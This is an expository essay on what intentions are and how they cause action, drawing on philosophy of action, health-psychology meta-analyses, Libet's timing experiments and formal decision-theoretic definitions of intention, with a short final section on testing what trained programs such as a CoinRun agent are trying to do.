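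The person reading a book didn't make players reveal their choice any sooner. This counts slightly against the idea that players were trying to make their goal clear to others, though they may not have felt watched. Players took longer to reveal their choice when they played alongside another player. The two usually ended up at different restaurants, in 70% of rounds with the program and 66% with a person, although the experimenters had told players that it didn't matter if both chose the same one. Cheng and colleagues think people treat a restaurant as taken once someone else is clearly heading for it.

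An audience can also weaken commitment. *When Intentions Go Public* describes experiments on intentions about who someone wants to become, such as an aspiring lawyer's intention to read law journals regularly. When others had noticed these intentions, people did less to carry them out.

### How people tell intentions from desires

Commitment makes people more predictable only if others expect them to keep to their intentions. *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people expected this of someone with conflicting desires. To form such expectations, onlookers must be able to distinguish what a person intends from what the person merely wants.

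Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, argue that people use three criteria to tell intentions from desires. The first is content, since we can want almost anything but intend only our own actions. In a sample from American newspapers and magazines, what people intended, planned or decided was about themselves in 98% of cases, compared with 63% for what they wanted, wished or hoped. "Intend" was also nearly always followed by "to" and a verb, which fits Thompson's point that we intend *to do* things.

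Malle and Knobe also gave students sentences with a missing verb. When the sentence was "I am serious: I _____ you to be back by midnight", 94% chose "want" or "hope". Without "you", the sentence was about the speaker's own action, and 82% chose "intend", "plan" or "decide".

The second criterion is the state's role in reasoning. People tend to treat desires as starting points and intentions as conclusions. In one example, Carl wants to show his relatives that he is generous, "so he _____ to make a large charity donation", and 97% of students chose an intention verb. Only 43% did when the sentence said instead that Carl didn't know much about charities, which suggests he was still thinking about it. But in the first version, about half the students chose "decide" and only 15% chose "intend". Since deciding means ending deliberation, the result may reflect the meaning of "decide" as much as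 how people think about intentions.

The third criterion is commitment. Students read that a woman _____ to move to Europe, with different details:

- If she had already given notice, 84% chose an intention verb.
- If she was going to move next year, 41% did.
- If she was going to move some day and it was her childhood dream, 15% did.

Malle and Knobe say that people show commitment by investing in a plan early, passing up alternatives and inviting blame if they fail. A player who walks back to the farther restaurant is passing up an alternative.

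In these studies, Malle and Knobe examine how people use the concepts of desire and intention, and deliberately leave aside what desires and intentions really are. Sinhababu could accept all their results and still say that "intend" is our word for a desire that is ready to produce action. The studies also don't test the equal-standing claim. The students could choose "want", "hope" and sometimes "need", but not "ought" or "have to", so their answers don't show whether people think a duty can lead to an intention without a want.

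## Health studies of whether intentions lead to action

Players of the navigation game kept to a goal for a few seconds, but health psychologists follow intentions for weeks or months. They ask people whether they intend to do something, such as exercise or go for a cancer test, and later check whether they did. If the nearest-cause claim is right that wants and duties lead to action only through an intention, intentions should predict behaviour better than wants do, and changing people's intentions should change what they do.

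### The theory of planned behaviour

Psychologists came to intention by their own route. Armitage and Christian, in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, trace it to the finding that people's attitudes often matched their behaviour poorly, which led researchers to look for something in between. The best-known theory of this kind comes from the psychologist Icek Ajzen, in Ajzen's *Theory of planned behavior* (1991). On this theory, three things would form Ruth's intention to go to the dentist:

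- her *attitude*, which is how good or bad she thinks going would be
- the *subjective norm*, which is the approval or pressure she expects from people who matter to her, such as her husband
- her *perceived behavioural control*, which is how far she thinks going is within her power.

Her intention and her perceived control then predict whether she goes.

Researchers often just ask people for their attitude, but they can also work it out from beliefs and values:

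A = Σ *b* × *e*

Here *b* is how likely the person thinks an outcome is, and *e* is how good or bad the outcome would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth rates her chance of clean teeth at 6 out of 7 and their value at +3, and her chance of pain at 4 out of 7 and its value at −2. Her attitude is then 18 − 8, or 10. This closely resembles the decision theorists' sum, so Ajzen's theory contains something like the belief-desire model. But the sum gives only an attitude, which affects behaviour through an intention.

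Ajzen describes intentions as signs of "how hard people are willing to try", which sounds more like the strength of a desire than like Bratman's idea of being settled on something. Researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree that they intend to exercise, and someone who circles 5 out of 7 may not have decided whether to exercise. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define intentions as decisions or self-instructions to act, which is closer to Bratman's view, but the questionnaires are much the same.

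People's answers distinguish intending from wanting to some extent. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, found that Ajzen's three factors predicted people's stated desires better than their stated intentions, while intentions predicted behaviour better than desires did. Sinhababu's account of intention would also lead us to expect this, so these studies don't test the irreducibility claim.

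### How well intentions predict behaviour

Armitage and Conner combined 185 studies and found that the theory accounted for 39% of the variation in people's intentions and 27% of the variation in their behaviour. A figure of 100% for behaviour would mean that people's answers perfectly predicted who acts. The figure was 31% when people reported their own behaviour but 21% when researchers observed them or used records, so some of the theory's success comes from people giving consistent answers.

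More recent figures are similar. Conner and Norman report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies. Squaring the correlation shows that intention alone accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

They also tested whether attitudes affect behaviour only through intentions. The correlation between attitudes and later behaviour fell from 0.30 to 0.12 after allowing for intentions. When they also allowed for past behaviour, to look only at changes in what people did, the link fell from 0.14 to 0.04, which isn't reliably different from zero. Both drops are what the nearest-cause claim predicts. But Simpson-Rojas (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the Theory of Planned Behavior in Physical Activity*, found that attitudes also had a link with exercise that didn't pass through intentions.

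### Social expectations and moral norms

A social expectation alone does not create a duty. Ruth may know that her husband thinks she should go to the dentist without having promised him anything. Newcastle University's *Theory of Planned Behaviour* describes the subjective norm as what people think those important to them want them to do. Someone can be aware of such a wish and see no obligation to follow it. People can also feel obliged to do something that nobody expects of them.

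Some researchers therefore also measure *moral norms*, a person's own sense of responsibility for doing something. *On the road to sustainability*, a 2025 transport study, distinguishes moral norms from subjective norms in this way and cites evidence that moral norms help predict who takes the bus.

How much moral norms add to the prediction of intentions depends on the behaviour. A 2024 study of littering, *Using an extended model of the reasoned action approach*, accounted for 50% of the variation in intentions to stop. Moral norms had a weight of 0.57 in the prediction, compared with 0.31 for perceived control and 0.20 for attitudes. The subjective norm had a weight of −0.15, so people who felt more social pressure intended slightly less to stop when the other factors were equal. In *Different types of mobile phone use while driving*, by contrast, intentions had a correlation of only 0.27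 with moral norms and 0.60 with perceived control. This may be because more people see littering as a moral matter. A 1998 review by Conner and Armitage found that adding moral norms explained, on average, about another 4% of the variation in intentions, much less than the littering study suggests.

*Rational decisions or moral obligations?* (2026), a review of research on low-carbon behaviour, finds that models that combine Ajzen's factors with moral obligation explain more than models that use Ajzen's factors alone. Conner and Norman say that people with strong moral norms are more likely to do what they intend.

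So a sense of duty seems to contribute something to intentions beyond what attitudes do. But as with Ben's bar bill, that sense of duty may itself be an aversion, and research on regret gives this possibility some support. *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (2008) combined 25 studies of 11,254 people and found a correlation of 0.47 between intending to do something and expecting to regret not doing it. Adding expected regret also improved predictions based on Ajzen's factors.

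### What happens when experimenters change intentions

An intention can predict an action without causing it. People who ran last month tend to say they intend to run next month, and they tend to do so, perhaps only out of habit. When Conner and Norman allowed for past behaviour, the correlation between intentions and behaviour fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

*Longitudinal tests of the theory of planned behaviour* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2023) combined 87 studies that followed people over time. The results supported the order Ajzen proposed and gave little evidence of influence in the reverse direction. But an unmeasured factor could still have caused both the intentions and the behaviour.

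Experiments deal with this problem better. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or a comparison group. They included only experiments in which the treatment strengthened people's intentions, and looked at how much behaviour then changed.

On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, measured as the difference between the treated and comparison groups' averages. A standard deviation measures how much individuals usually vary. Psychologists call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 puts the average treated person ahead of about 64% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

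Some of that 0.36 probably did not come from changes in intentions. Conner and Norman report that Webb and Sheeran found 15 more experiments whose treatments had barely changed intentions, and behaviour still changed by 0.20. A treatment might, for example, make people more confident that they can do something they already intend to do. However, treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57, which suggests that changes in intentions caused some of the change in behaviour.

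Later reviews of narrower topics had varying results. In 11 experiments on exercise, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, intentions changed by 0.64 and behaviour by 0.41.

*The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy*, by Sheeran, Maki and colleagues, combined 193 experimental tests of changes in attitudes, social norms or people's confidence in their abilities. According to Conner and Norman, the 87 treatments that changed attitudes changed them by 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38, and changes in intentions explained only part of the effect on behaviour.

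These results show that wants can affect behaviour without first changing people's stated plans. They don't show that wants can do so without any intention, which would contradict the nearest-cause claim. People report in the questionnaires what they intend to do over the coming weeks. Someone who has come to like fruit may take an apple from a bowl, though she never told a researcher that she intended to eat more fruit. She may still intend to take the apple as she reaches for it.

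### People who intend to act and don't

A correlation between intention and action doesn't show whether people fail to do what they intend or do things they never intended. Prestwich (2015) describes how Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran distinguished these cases by sorting people into four groups, based on whether they had intended to act and whether they had acted. In a 2002 review of studies of condom use, exercise and cancer screening, Sheeran found that typically 47% of those who intended to act didn't, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did. For behaviour of this kind, people rarely act without an intention, but an intention is followed by action only about half the time.

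Intentions predict behaviour much better when they stay stable. In one study that Conner and Norman report, intentions had a correlation of 0.60 with behaviour among people whose intentions stayed much the same over time, and 0.27 among people whose intentions changed more. This fits Bratman's view that intentions are useful because they resist reconsideration. It is also unsurprising, since we wouldn't expect an intention someone had dropped to predict what she did.

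Competing goals and the difficulty of some actions also keep people from doing what they intend. Intentions predict health behaviour less well among poorer people, perhaps because they need more time, money and effort to reach the same goal. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research* (Hagger and Hamilton, 2025) reports a review of 39 tests across ten health behaviours, which shows that intentions predict action better among people who think they have control over it. Ruth may firmly intend to see the dentist and still not go, because her employer won't give her Thursday morning off.

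### Plans of the form "when X happens, I will do Y"

Many people who fail to act on an intention have forgotten or let the moment pass. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer suggested that they decide in advance on a cue for acting. Such a plan, called an *implementation intention*, has the form "when X happens, I will do Y". Ruth, who already intends to go to the dentist, might tell herself, "When the nine o'clock news starts on Thursday, I will put on my coat and walk to the bus stop."

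In a 1997 trial, Orbell, Sarah Hodgkins and Sheeran asked women about examining their breasts for lumps in the next month, and had some of them write down when and where they would do it. Among the women who strongly intended to do the examination, 100% of those who had written a plan later said they had done it, compared with 53% of those who hadn't. Both groups had the intention, so the difference came from writing the plan.

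Few trials have such striking results. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) report an average effect of 0.65 across 94 studies with more than 8,000 people. The newest and largest analysis, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), covers 642 tests. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the studies measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. They were larger when plans had an if-then form, which suggests that plans do more than remind people of what they meant to do. They were also larger when people rehearsed their plans and when they were highly motivated. The effect of motivation suggests that a plan can't do much for someone who doesn't care about the goal.

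Gollwitzer and Oettingen explain the effect by saying that people hand over control to the cue. When the news starts, Ruth gets her coat without having to think about whether it's time. Her intention is still a cause of what she does, and a distinction that Pacherie takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske in *The Causal Role(s) of Intentions* helps explain how. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press *triggers* the ringing, but the wiring is the reason the press makes the bell ring. Dretske calls the wiring a *structuring* cause. In the same way, the news triggers Ruth's walk to the bus stop, and her plan is why the news has that effect on her.

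### Libet's timing experiments

Brain research in the 1980s seemed to show that conscious intentions come too late to cause anything. Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Participants watched a dot moving quickly round a clock face and afterwards reported where it was when they first felt the urge to move.

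When Libet averaged many recordings, he found that a slow build-up of electrical activity, the *readiness potential*, began about 550 milliseconds before the muscles moved. People reported feeling the urge to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain had "decided" to move about a third of a second before the person was aware of deciding. The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further and argued that conscious intentions never cause the actions they match.

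Alfred Mele answered both of them in his book *Effective Intentions* (2009). He thinks Libet's results don't show that the brain activity at 550 milliseconds was a decision. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suggests that it could be an urge, a preparation to move, or something that leads to one. He also doubts that people can report so exactly when they became aware of an intention. And even if they do become aware of it late, they may have had the intention earlier without being conscious of it.

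Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, adds that conscious intentions can have unconscious causes and still be causes themselves. Lighting a fuse causes it to burn, and the burning still causes the firecracker to explode. He also objects to generalizing from Libet's task to all decisions. Participants had no reason to flex at one moment rather than another, so they could only pick one, as Leila picked a train. Someone deciding whether to accept a job has reasons to consider and usually does consider them.

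Wegner also relied on cases in which people act without knowing it. For example, some helpers who steadied the hands of people with severe speech difficulties at a keyboard were unknowingly choosing the letters themselves. Mele accepts such cases but sees no reason to think that all actions must work the same way.

His positive evidence comes from implementation intentions, which he discusses in chapter 7 of *Effective Intentions*. Bet On It's *Free Intentions* picks out the same argument from his later book *Free* as his strongest. The women who planned their examinations consciously chose a time and place, wrote them down, and were then much more likely to carry out the examination. It is hard to explain this if conscious intentions, or the brain states that go with them, do nothing. (Mele counts an intention as effective if either it or the matching brain state is among the causes of the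 action, because no experiment could separate the two.)

This is good evidence about intentions that people form days or weeks ahead, but weaker evidence about the last half second before a movement, which Libet studied. A defender of Libet could agree that Ruth's conscious plan on Monday gets her to the bus stop on Thursday, and still think that she becomes aware of each step only after her brain has started it. Even then, conscious intentions would still have most of the influence that people ordinarily think they have.

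The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Mele leaves one worry unanswered. Libet's results disturb some people because they think a free choice must begin with the person, and the results suggest that every choice has earlier causes in the brain. Telling them that a decision can be a later cause of the action won't reassure them. But their worry is about freedom, and the claim that intentions are the nearest causes of actions allows intentions to have causes of their own.

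### What the readiness potential may be

Libet assumed that the readiness potential shows the brain preparing a particular movement from the moment the build-up starts. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, argue that the slow build-up may come from the way researchers average the recordings. In their model, brain activity *x* drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. Over a short time d*t*, the activity changes by:

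d*x* = (*I* − *kx*) d*t* + noise

*I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task. *kx* is a leak, which pulls the activity back down more strongly the higher it gets. The push and the leak soon balance below the threshold, and random noise then largely determines when the activity crosses it.

If someone recorded the water level at a sea wall that waves occasionally splash over, lined up the recordings at the moment of each splash and averaged them, the average would rise before the splash. But nothing at the start of that rise made a splash inevitable. Researchers look only at the stretches of brain activity that end in a movement, so their average would rise in the same way even if nothing had been decided until the very end.

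On this account, the decision comes when the activity crosses the threshold, roughly 150 to 200 milliseconds before the movement. This is about when people say they decided, so their reports may be accurate. The account also explains why researchers can predict single movements from the signal only slightly better than chance. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* notes that in about a third of trials, the electrical change before a button press goes in the opposite direction to the average.

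Schurger and colleagues say the question is still open, although they think their explanation is simpler. A more recent experiment, reported in *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025), gives them some support. Students pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. Sometimes a tone sounded first, and they then had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to press. Some earlier studies had found a build-up of brain activity before the tone only when people answered yes. Gavenas and his co-authors suspected that those studies had included trials in which people were already too close to moving to stop. When they excluded such trials, brain activity before the tone was much the same whether people answered yes or no. The early part of the readiness potential therefore doesn't seem to mark the start of a conscious intention, though the main analysis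 covered only 20 students.

*The performance of mind* (2026) argues that the people in Libet's experiment consciously decided to flex their wrists when they agreed to take part. At most, they learned late exactly when they would do so.

### What habit explains

Intentions have a moderate effect on what people do. In health studies, people carry out about half of their intentions, and a fairly large change in an intention produces a smaller change in behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016) point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that much everyday behaviour is habitual or a response to cues, so it may continue regardless of what a person intends.

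Hagger and Hamilton report that habit and intentions each help to predict health behaviour, even when the other is taken into account. Habit matters more for simple things that people do often in the same surroundings, such as snacking in front of the television, than for something like a cancer test, which people have only every few years. This helps to explain why intentions are least effective for the behaviours people most want to change. Conner and Norman report that treatments aimed at changing attitudes have larger effects when they encourage people to start doing something than when they encourage them to cut down.

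It is less clear that habitual actions happen without any intention. Mele describes arriving at his office and unlocking the door. He wasn't uncertain about what to do, so he had nothing to decide, but he thinks he intended to unlock the door and did so intentionally. On his view, a habit can produce an intention without a decision. If he is right, someone who eats crisps every evening after resolving to stop has two conflicting intentions, one she formed on purpose and another that arises each time she reaches for the bag. If he is wrong, habits lead to action without an intention, and the nearest-cause claim doesn't apply to much of what people do every day. Health questionnaires can't settle this, because they measure only the intentions people form on purpose.

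## Two video games, a watered plant and what an agent is trying to do

Health researchers learn what people intend by asking them. More often, we infer people's intentions from what they do, which can be difficult even when we can see everything they do and know what they want.

Bratman describes a player, whom we can call Nadia. She is good at a difficult video game in which she steers a missile into a target. She is ambidextrous, so she plays two of these games at once, one with each hand. She will get a reward for hitting either target, but she knows that she can't hit both, because the games are linked and shut down if both missiles are about to hit.

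Suppose, with invented numbers, that each missile she steers has a 30% chance of being on course. If she plays one game, she has a 30% chance of the reward. If she plays both, she has a 42% chance of the reward (2 × 0.3 × 0.7, the chance that exactly one missile is on course) and only a 9% chance of a shutdown. So she sensibly plays both, and she hits the first target.

### Whether Nadia intended to hit the target

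Most people would say that she did. They would be relying on what Bratman calls the *Simple View*, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. He thinks that Nadia's case refutes it:

1. Nadia hits the first target intentionally. She wanted to hit it, steered towards it and succeeded through skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intended to hit it.
3. She was trying just as hard to hit the second target, with the same skill and the same doubts, so she intended to hit that one too.
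4. She knew that she couldn't hit both, so it would be irrational to intend to hit each, as it would be for Leila to intend to take both trains.
5. But Nadia isn't being irrational at all.

A defender of the Simple View could reply that all Nadia did intentionally was hit *one of the two* targets. Bratman agrees that this would be true of someone with a single gun who can only aim roughly at two targets standing close together. But Nadia watches each target separately and corrects each missile by what she sees. Another reply is that only intentions for the future have to be consistent. Bratman answers that Nadia may have planned her games that morning as part of her day, and that we don't allow people more contradictions in their beliefs about the present than in those about the future.

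On his own view, Nadia intends something other than to hit the first target, perhaps to *try* to hit each target, or to hit each one if she can. She hits the first target intentionally because she wanted to hit it, therefore intended to try, and succeeded, through skill, in the way she was trying to.

If Bratman is right, Nadia had no effective intention to hit the target, since the intention that led to the hit was an intention to try. The nearest-cause claim can still be true, because an intention still comes between her desire for the reward and her action. But we can't assume that people intended everything they did intentionally.

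### McCann's reply

Hugh McCann defended the Simple View. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objected in 1991 that Bratman ends up with too many states that resemble intentions. Bratman admits that Nadia moves her hand "with the intention" of hitting the first target, but he thinks the phrase is ambiguous and here means only that a desire to hit the target guides her. McCann complained that this separates the intention with which someone acts from intending, when a theory of intention should explain what they have in common.

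Counting the guiding desire as an intention would be simpler. Nadia would then intend to hit each target, and good reasons, such as a better chance of the reward, could outweigh the demand for consistency. Bratman answers that she doesn't need to violate the demand, because trying for both targets gives her the better chance whether or not she intends to hit them.

The disagreement is therefore about whether trying to hit something already involves intending to hit it. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, lists the claim that it does among the reasons philosophers have given for saying that Nadia intends both hits. Another is that having a settled goal is the same as intending it. In Bratman's favour, however, Nadia isn't settled on hitting the first target in the way that Leila is settled on taking the coastal train. Leila packs for that train and tells Omar where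 to board, whereas Nadia wouldn't make any plans that depended on her hitting the first target and missing the second.

Núñez also suggests a weaker rule that people on either side could accept. It forbids Nadia to intend both hits only if she believes that *intending* one would prevent the other. She doesn't believe this, because the targets are hard to hit and she may fail at either. If the second target were so easy that she was sure to hit it once she intended to, she would expect that intention to prevent her from hitting the first, and the rule would forbid her to intend both. The rule also forbids Leila to intend to take both trains, since she expects to take whichever train she intends to.

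But the rule seems too weak to be the only one. Suppose an absent-minded cyclist intends to stop at the bookshop on his way home and also intends to stop at the swimming pool, though he has time for only one. He may well forget either stop, so he doesn't believe that intending one would prevent the other. The rule permits both intentions, yet he clearly hasn't made up his mind.

McCann's position gives some reason to doubt the irreducibility claim. Bratman distinguished intentions from desires partly because intentions have to be consistent. If people may have conflicting intentions whenever that is useful, the difference is smaller than he thought. However we describe Nadia's case, some difference remains, because Leila wants to take each of two trains equally but has settled on one.

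### Effects that people foresee but don't intend

Bratman has another reason for rejecting the Simple View. He imagines a runner who intends to run a marathon and knows that it will wear down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom. The runner notices the damage as he runs and carries on. Bratman thinks that the runner wears the sneakers down intentionally but doesn't intend to. The runner doesn't work out how to make sure that they wear down, as he would work out how to reach the track by nine if he intended to do that.

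This distinction also applies to two men who pump poisoned water into a house. Anscombe's man wants the people inside to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another man, who takes a job pumping the water and continues after he realizes the water is poisoned. He poisons the people intentionally, though he neither wants nor intends to harm them. If they went away for the week, Anscombe's man would have to change his plans, but the other man could keep pumping and collect his pay. Their different aims make no difference to the victims, and many people would blame both men for murder.

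Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, reports that most people speak this way. In a study by Joshua Knobe, people were willing to say that someone had intentionally brought about an effect he foresaw, but most avoided saying that he intended it. Peet still thinks that the hired man has decided something about the people in the house, because he thought about their deaths and went ahead. He proposes that the man intends to kill them *rather than stop pumping* but doesn't intend to kill them *rather than let them live*. If so, the Simple View could be true in a version that says anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it rather than some alternative.

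Nadia could likewise intend to hit the first target rather than hit nothing, and also intend to hit the second rather than hit nothing. These intentions don't conflict. Peet accepts that, unlike the intentions Bratman describes, such intentions need not control what someone does or rule out incompatible plans. He compares their structure to that of preferences. They are close to what Brandom thinks preferences are, which is commitments to choose one thing over another. Peet doesn't mind if others keep the word "intention" for the stronger state, and he grants that the Simple View is then strictly false.

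### Two people who visit their father every Sunday

The two men at the pump move their arms in the same way, but we can tell them apart by asking what each would do if the house were empty. We can tell a want from a duty by the same method.

Clara and her brother Hugh visit their father every Sunday. Clara goes because she enjoys his company. Hugh finds the visits dull but has promised to go. Someone who saw only the visits could explain them by attributing the same desire to both siblings. A model in which a visit is worth 5 to each of them and a free Sunday is worth 3 correctly predicts that they both go every week.

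Now suppose that their father releases Hugh from his promise, or that a family quarrel leaves both children cold towards him. We would expect this:

| What happens | Clara | Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | visits | visits |
| Father releases Hugh from his promise | visits | stays at home |
| Affection fades | stays at home | visits |

The simple model can't predict these differences because it gives both children the same desire with the same strength. A better model splits the value of a visit into *A*, which depends on affection, and *P*, which depends on a promise. For Clara, *A* is 5 and *P* is 0, and for Hugh, *A* is 0 and *P* is 5. From the ordinary Sundays, we can infer only that *A* + *P* is greater than 3. We learn the separate values only when the promise or the affection is no longer there.

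A Humean can adopt the better model and call *P* the strength of Hugh's desire to keep his promises. So the example, like Ben's bar bill, doesn't show that a duty can move someone without a want. It does show that two people can behave identically for years but have different reasons, and that we may need to know what they would do in other circumstances to tell those reasons apart.

### Alice waters her plants

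Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use this kind of question to define the intention with which an agent acts. Their agents can be people or computer programs. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome *o* by an action *a* if there is another action *a′* that would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to cause *o* too. In terms of expected utility, the test is:

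EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed)

Alice waters her plants, and they grow. Suppose their growth is worth 10 to her and the effort of watering takes away 1. Watering is then worth 9, while not watering is worth 0 because the plants would die. If the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway, not watering would be worth 10, so she wouldn't water them. Alice therefore waters the plants with the intention of making them grow.

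Watering also makes the path wet, which Alice doesn't care about. If the path were going to be wet anyway, not watering would still be worth 0, so she doesn't intend to wet it. The definition therefore separates intended effects from merely foreseen ones, much as Bratman does. It also counts means as intended. If Alice has to fill a can before watering, she intends to fill it, because she could skip that step if the can were already full.

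When an agent has several reasons for an action, guaranteeing one of the outcomes it wants may not change what it does. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a woman gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to save tax. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which is not one of her reasons for giving. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 5. Giving is then worth 12 − 5, or 7. If she could have one benefit without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. If she could have two, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not give.

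Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that together pass the test and contain no smaller set that also passes. Here any two of the benefits form such a set. Each benefit belongs to at least one of these sets, so she intends all three. The mailing list belongs to none of them, because any passing set that included it would still pass without it.

### The nephew who runs over his uncle

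Louis wants to kill his uncle and is driving to the uncle's house to do it. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Philosophers have discussed this case for decades as an example of deviant causation, like the case of the unnerved climber.

Ward and colleagues apply their test to the world as the agent believes it to be. Louis doesn't know that the pedestrian is his uncle, so as he sees it, running over the pedestrian wouldn't kill his uncle. By their test, he therefore doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. This is the right result, but it depends on his mistake. If he had recognized his uncle just before his nerves made him swerve, he still wouldn't have killed him intentionally, but his beliefs would no longer explain why.

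An earlier paper, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), deals with this problem by counting an action as intended only if the agent had at least one other option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the unnerved climber has no alternative to letting go, so he doesn't let go intentionally. The same could be true of Louis when he loses control. But whoever builds the model has to decide whether the climber had a choice, and it is hard to see how they could do that without already knowing whether he let go on purpose.

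### The definition applied to the video games

Nadia's case is a useful test because philosophers disagree about what she intends. Suppose the reward is worth 10 to her and the effort of playing is worth −1. Playing both games is then worth 0.42 × 10 − 1 = 3.2, and not playing is worth 0.

Each target accounts for half of her 42% chance of a hit. Suppose that in the cases where she would have hit the first target, she was guaranteed that hit even if she didn't play. Not playing would be worth 0.21 × 10, or 2.1, so she would still play. If she was guaranteed the hits on the second target as well, not playing would be worth 4.2, and she wouldn't play. The two hits pass the test only together, so on this definition she intends each of them.

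That sounds like the Simple View, but Nadia's intentions don't conflict, because Ward and colleagues tie each intended outcome to the circumstances in which it occurs. Nadia intends to hit the first target in cases where only her first missile is on course, and the second in cases where only her second is, and no case belongs to both groups. This is close to Bratman's suggestion that she intends to hit each target *if she can*.

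The result depends on which variables we put into the model. I used one for each target, but someone else might use a single variable for whether Nadia hits any target. Guaranteeing a hit would again make not playing worth 4.2, so she would intend to hit a target, but the model would contain nothing about which target. Bratman thought this description left out something important, because each target separately guides one of her hands. We can't use the formula to choose between the two descriptions, because we have to choose the variables before we can apply it.

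### What the alternatives are

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the answer can also depend on which other actions we compare. In one of their examples, a philanthropist can choose between two programmes or do nothing. He values each school and each clinic at 1, and running either programme costs him 1:

| Choice | Schools | Clinics | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 5 | 4 | 8 |
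| Second programme | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

He chooses the first programme. If the five schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second, which would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1, or 9. If the four clinics were guaranteed, he would stay with the first. So he intends to support the schools but not the clinics, which seems wrong for someone who cares about both equally.

If we compare the first programme only with doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools makes doing nothing worth 5 and guaranteeing the clinics makes it worth 4, both less than the first programme's 8. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 9, so the philanthropist intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action with what the person would do by default, or sometimes with what others expect of him. This is sensible, since we often talk this way. Asked why he chose the first programme *instead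 of the second*, the philanthropist will naturally mention the schools. But then there may be no single answer to what he intends until we specify the alternative.

Ward and colleagues keep this choice of alternatives but change another part of the earlier definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed that a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die if the operation fails. Ward and colleagues report that the pair solved this by saying an agent intends only the best outcome the action might have. They object with the example of a program that recommends videos and gains points when a user watches. Its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition would count this as what the program intends, even though the program can't make it happen. Under Ward and colleagues'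 definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its choice affects.

### Intention without a state of intending

Under these definitions, what an agent intends depends on what it believes and how much it values each outcome. A Humean should welcome this, because it explains the intention with which someone acts in terms of desires and beliefs, as Davidson did in 1963. Ward and colleagues say they define only this kind of intention, not intentions for the future or intentions as mental states.

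Davidson's challenge is a problem for Ward and colleagues. Larry goes to Gus for a haircut, though he also wants a cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Suppose the haircut is worth 5 to him, the soda is worth 2 and the trip takes away 1, so going is worth 6. If he were guaranteed the haircut even if he stayed at home, staying would be worth 5. If he were guaranteed only the soda, it would be worth 2. He would stay only if he were guaranteed both, so by their definition he intends to get both, even though only the haircut moved him to go. Ward and colleagues could reply that the soda should have a value of 0 in the model, because the values should include only what influenced his choice. But then we couldn't learn the values just from what Larry likes, because they would have to describe what caused him to go.

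The definition also can't explain why Leila has kept to her choice of the coastal train since Monday. When she takes it on Saturday, the definition implies that she intends to reach her sister, compared with staying at home. Compared with taking the inland train, she intends nothing, because the inland train is just as good even with no outcome guaranteed. Bratman thought desires and beliefs couldn't supply the part of intention that keeps her to her choice. The definition isn't meant to cover that part, so it is no evidence that they can.

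We also can't use the definition to determine whether Hugh needs a desire to keep his promise, because the model includes the promise only as something he values.

### Testing trained systems from outside

Programmers who build an agent with separate records of its desires and intentions can look up what it intends, but nobody writes such records into a system that learns its behaviour from examples or rewards. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second version of their definition that doesn't require us to know an agent's beliefs or values. We guarantee an outcome, and if the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

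They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin right in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept going right. Getting the coin wasn't enough to change its behaviour, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was, and no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was close by.

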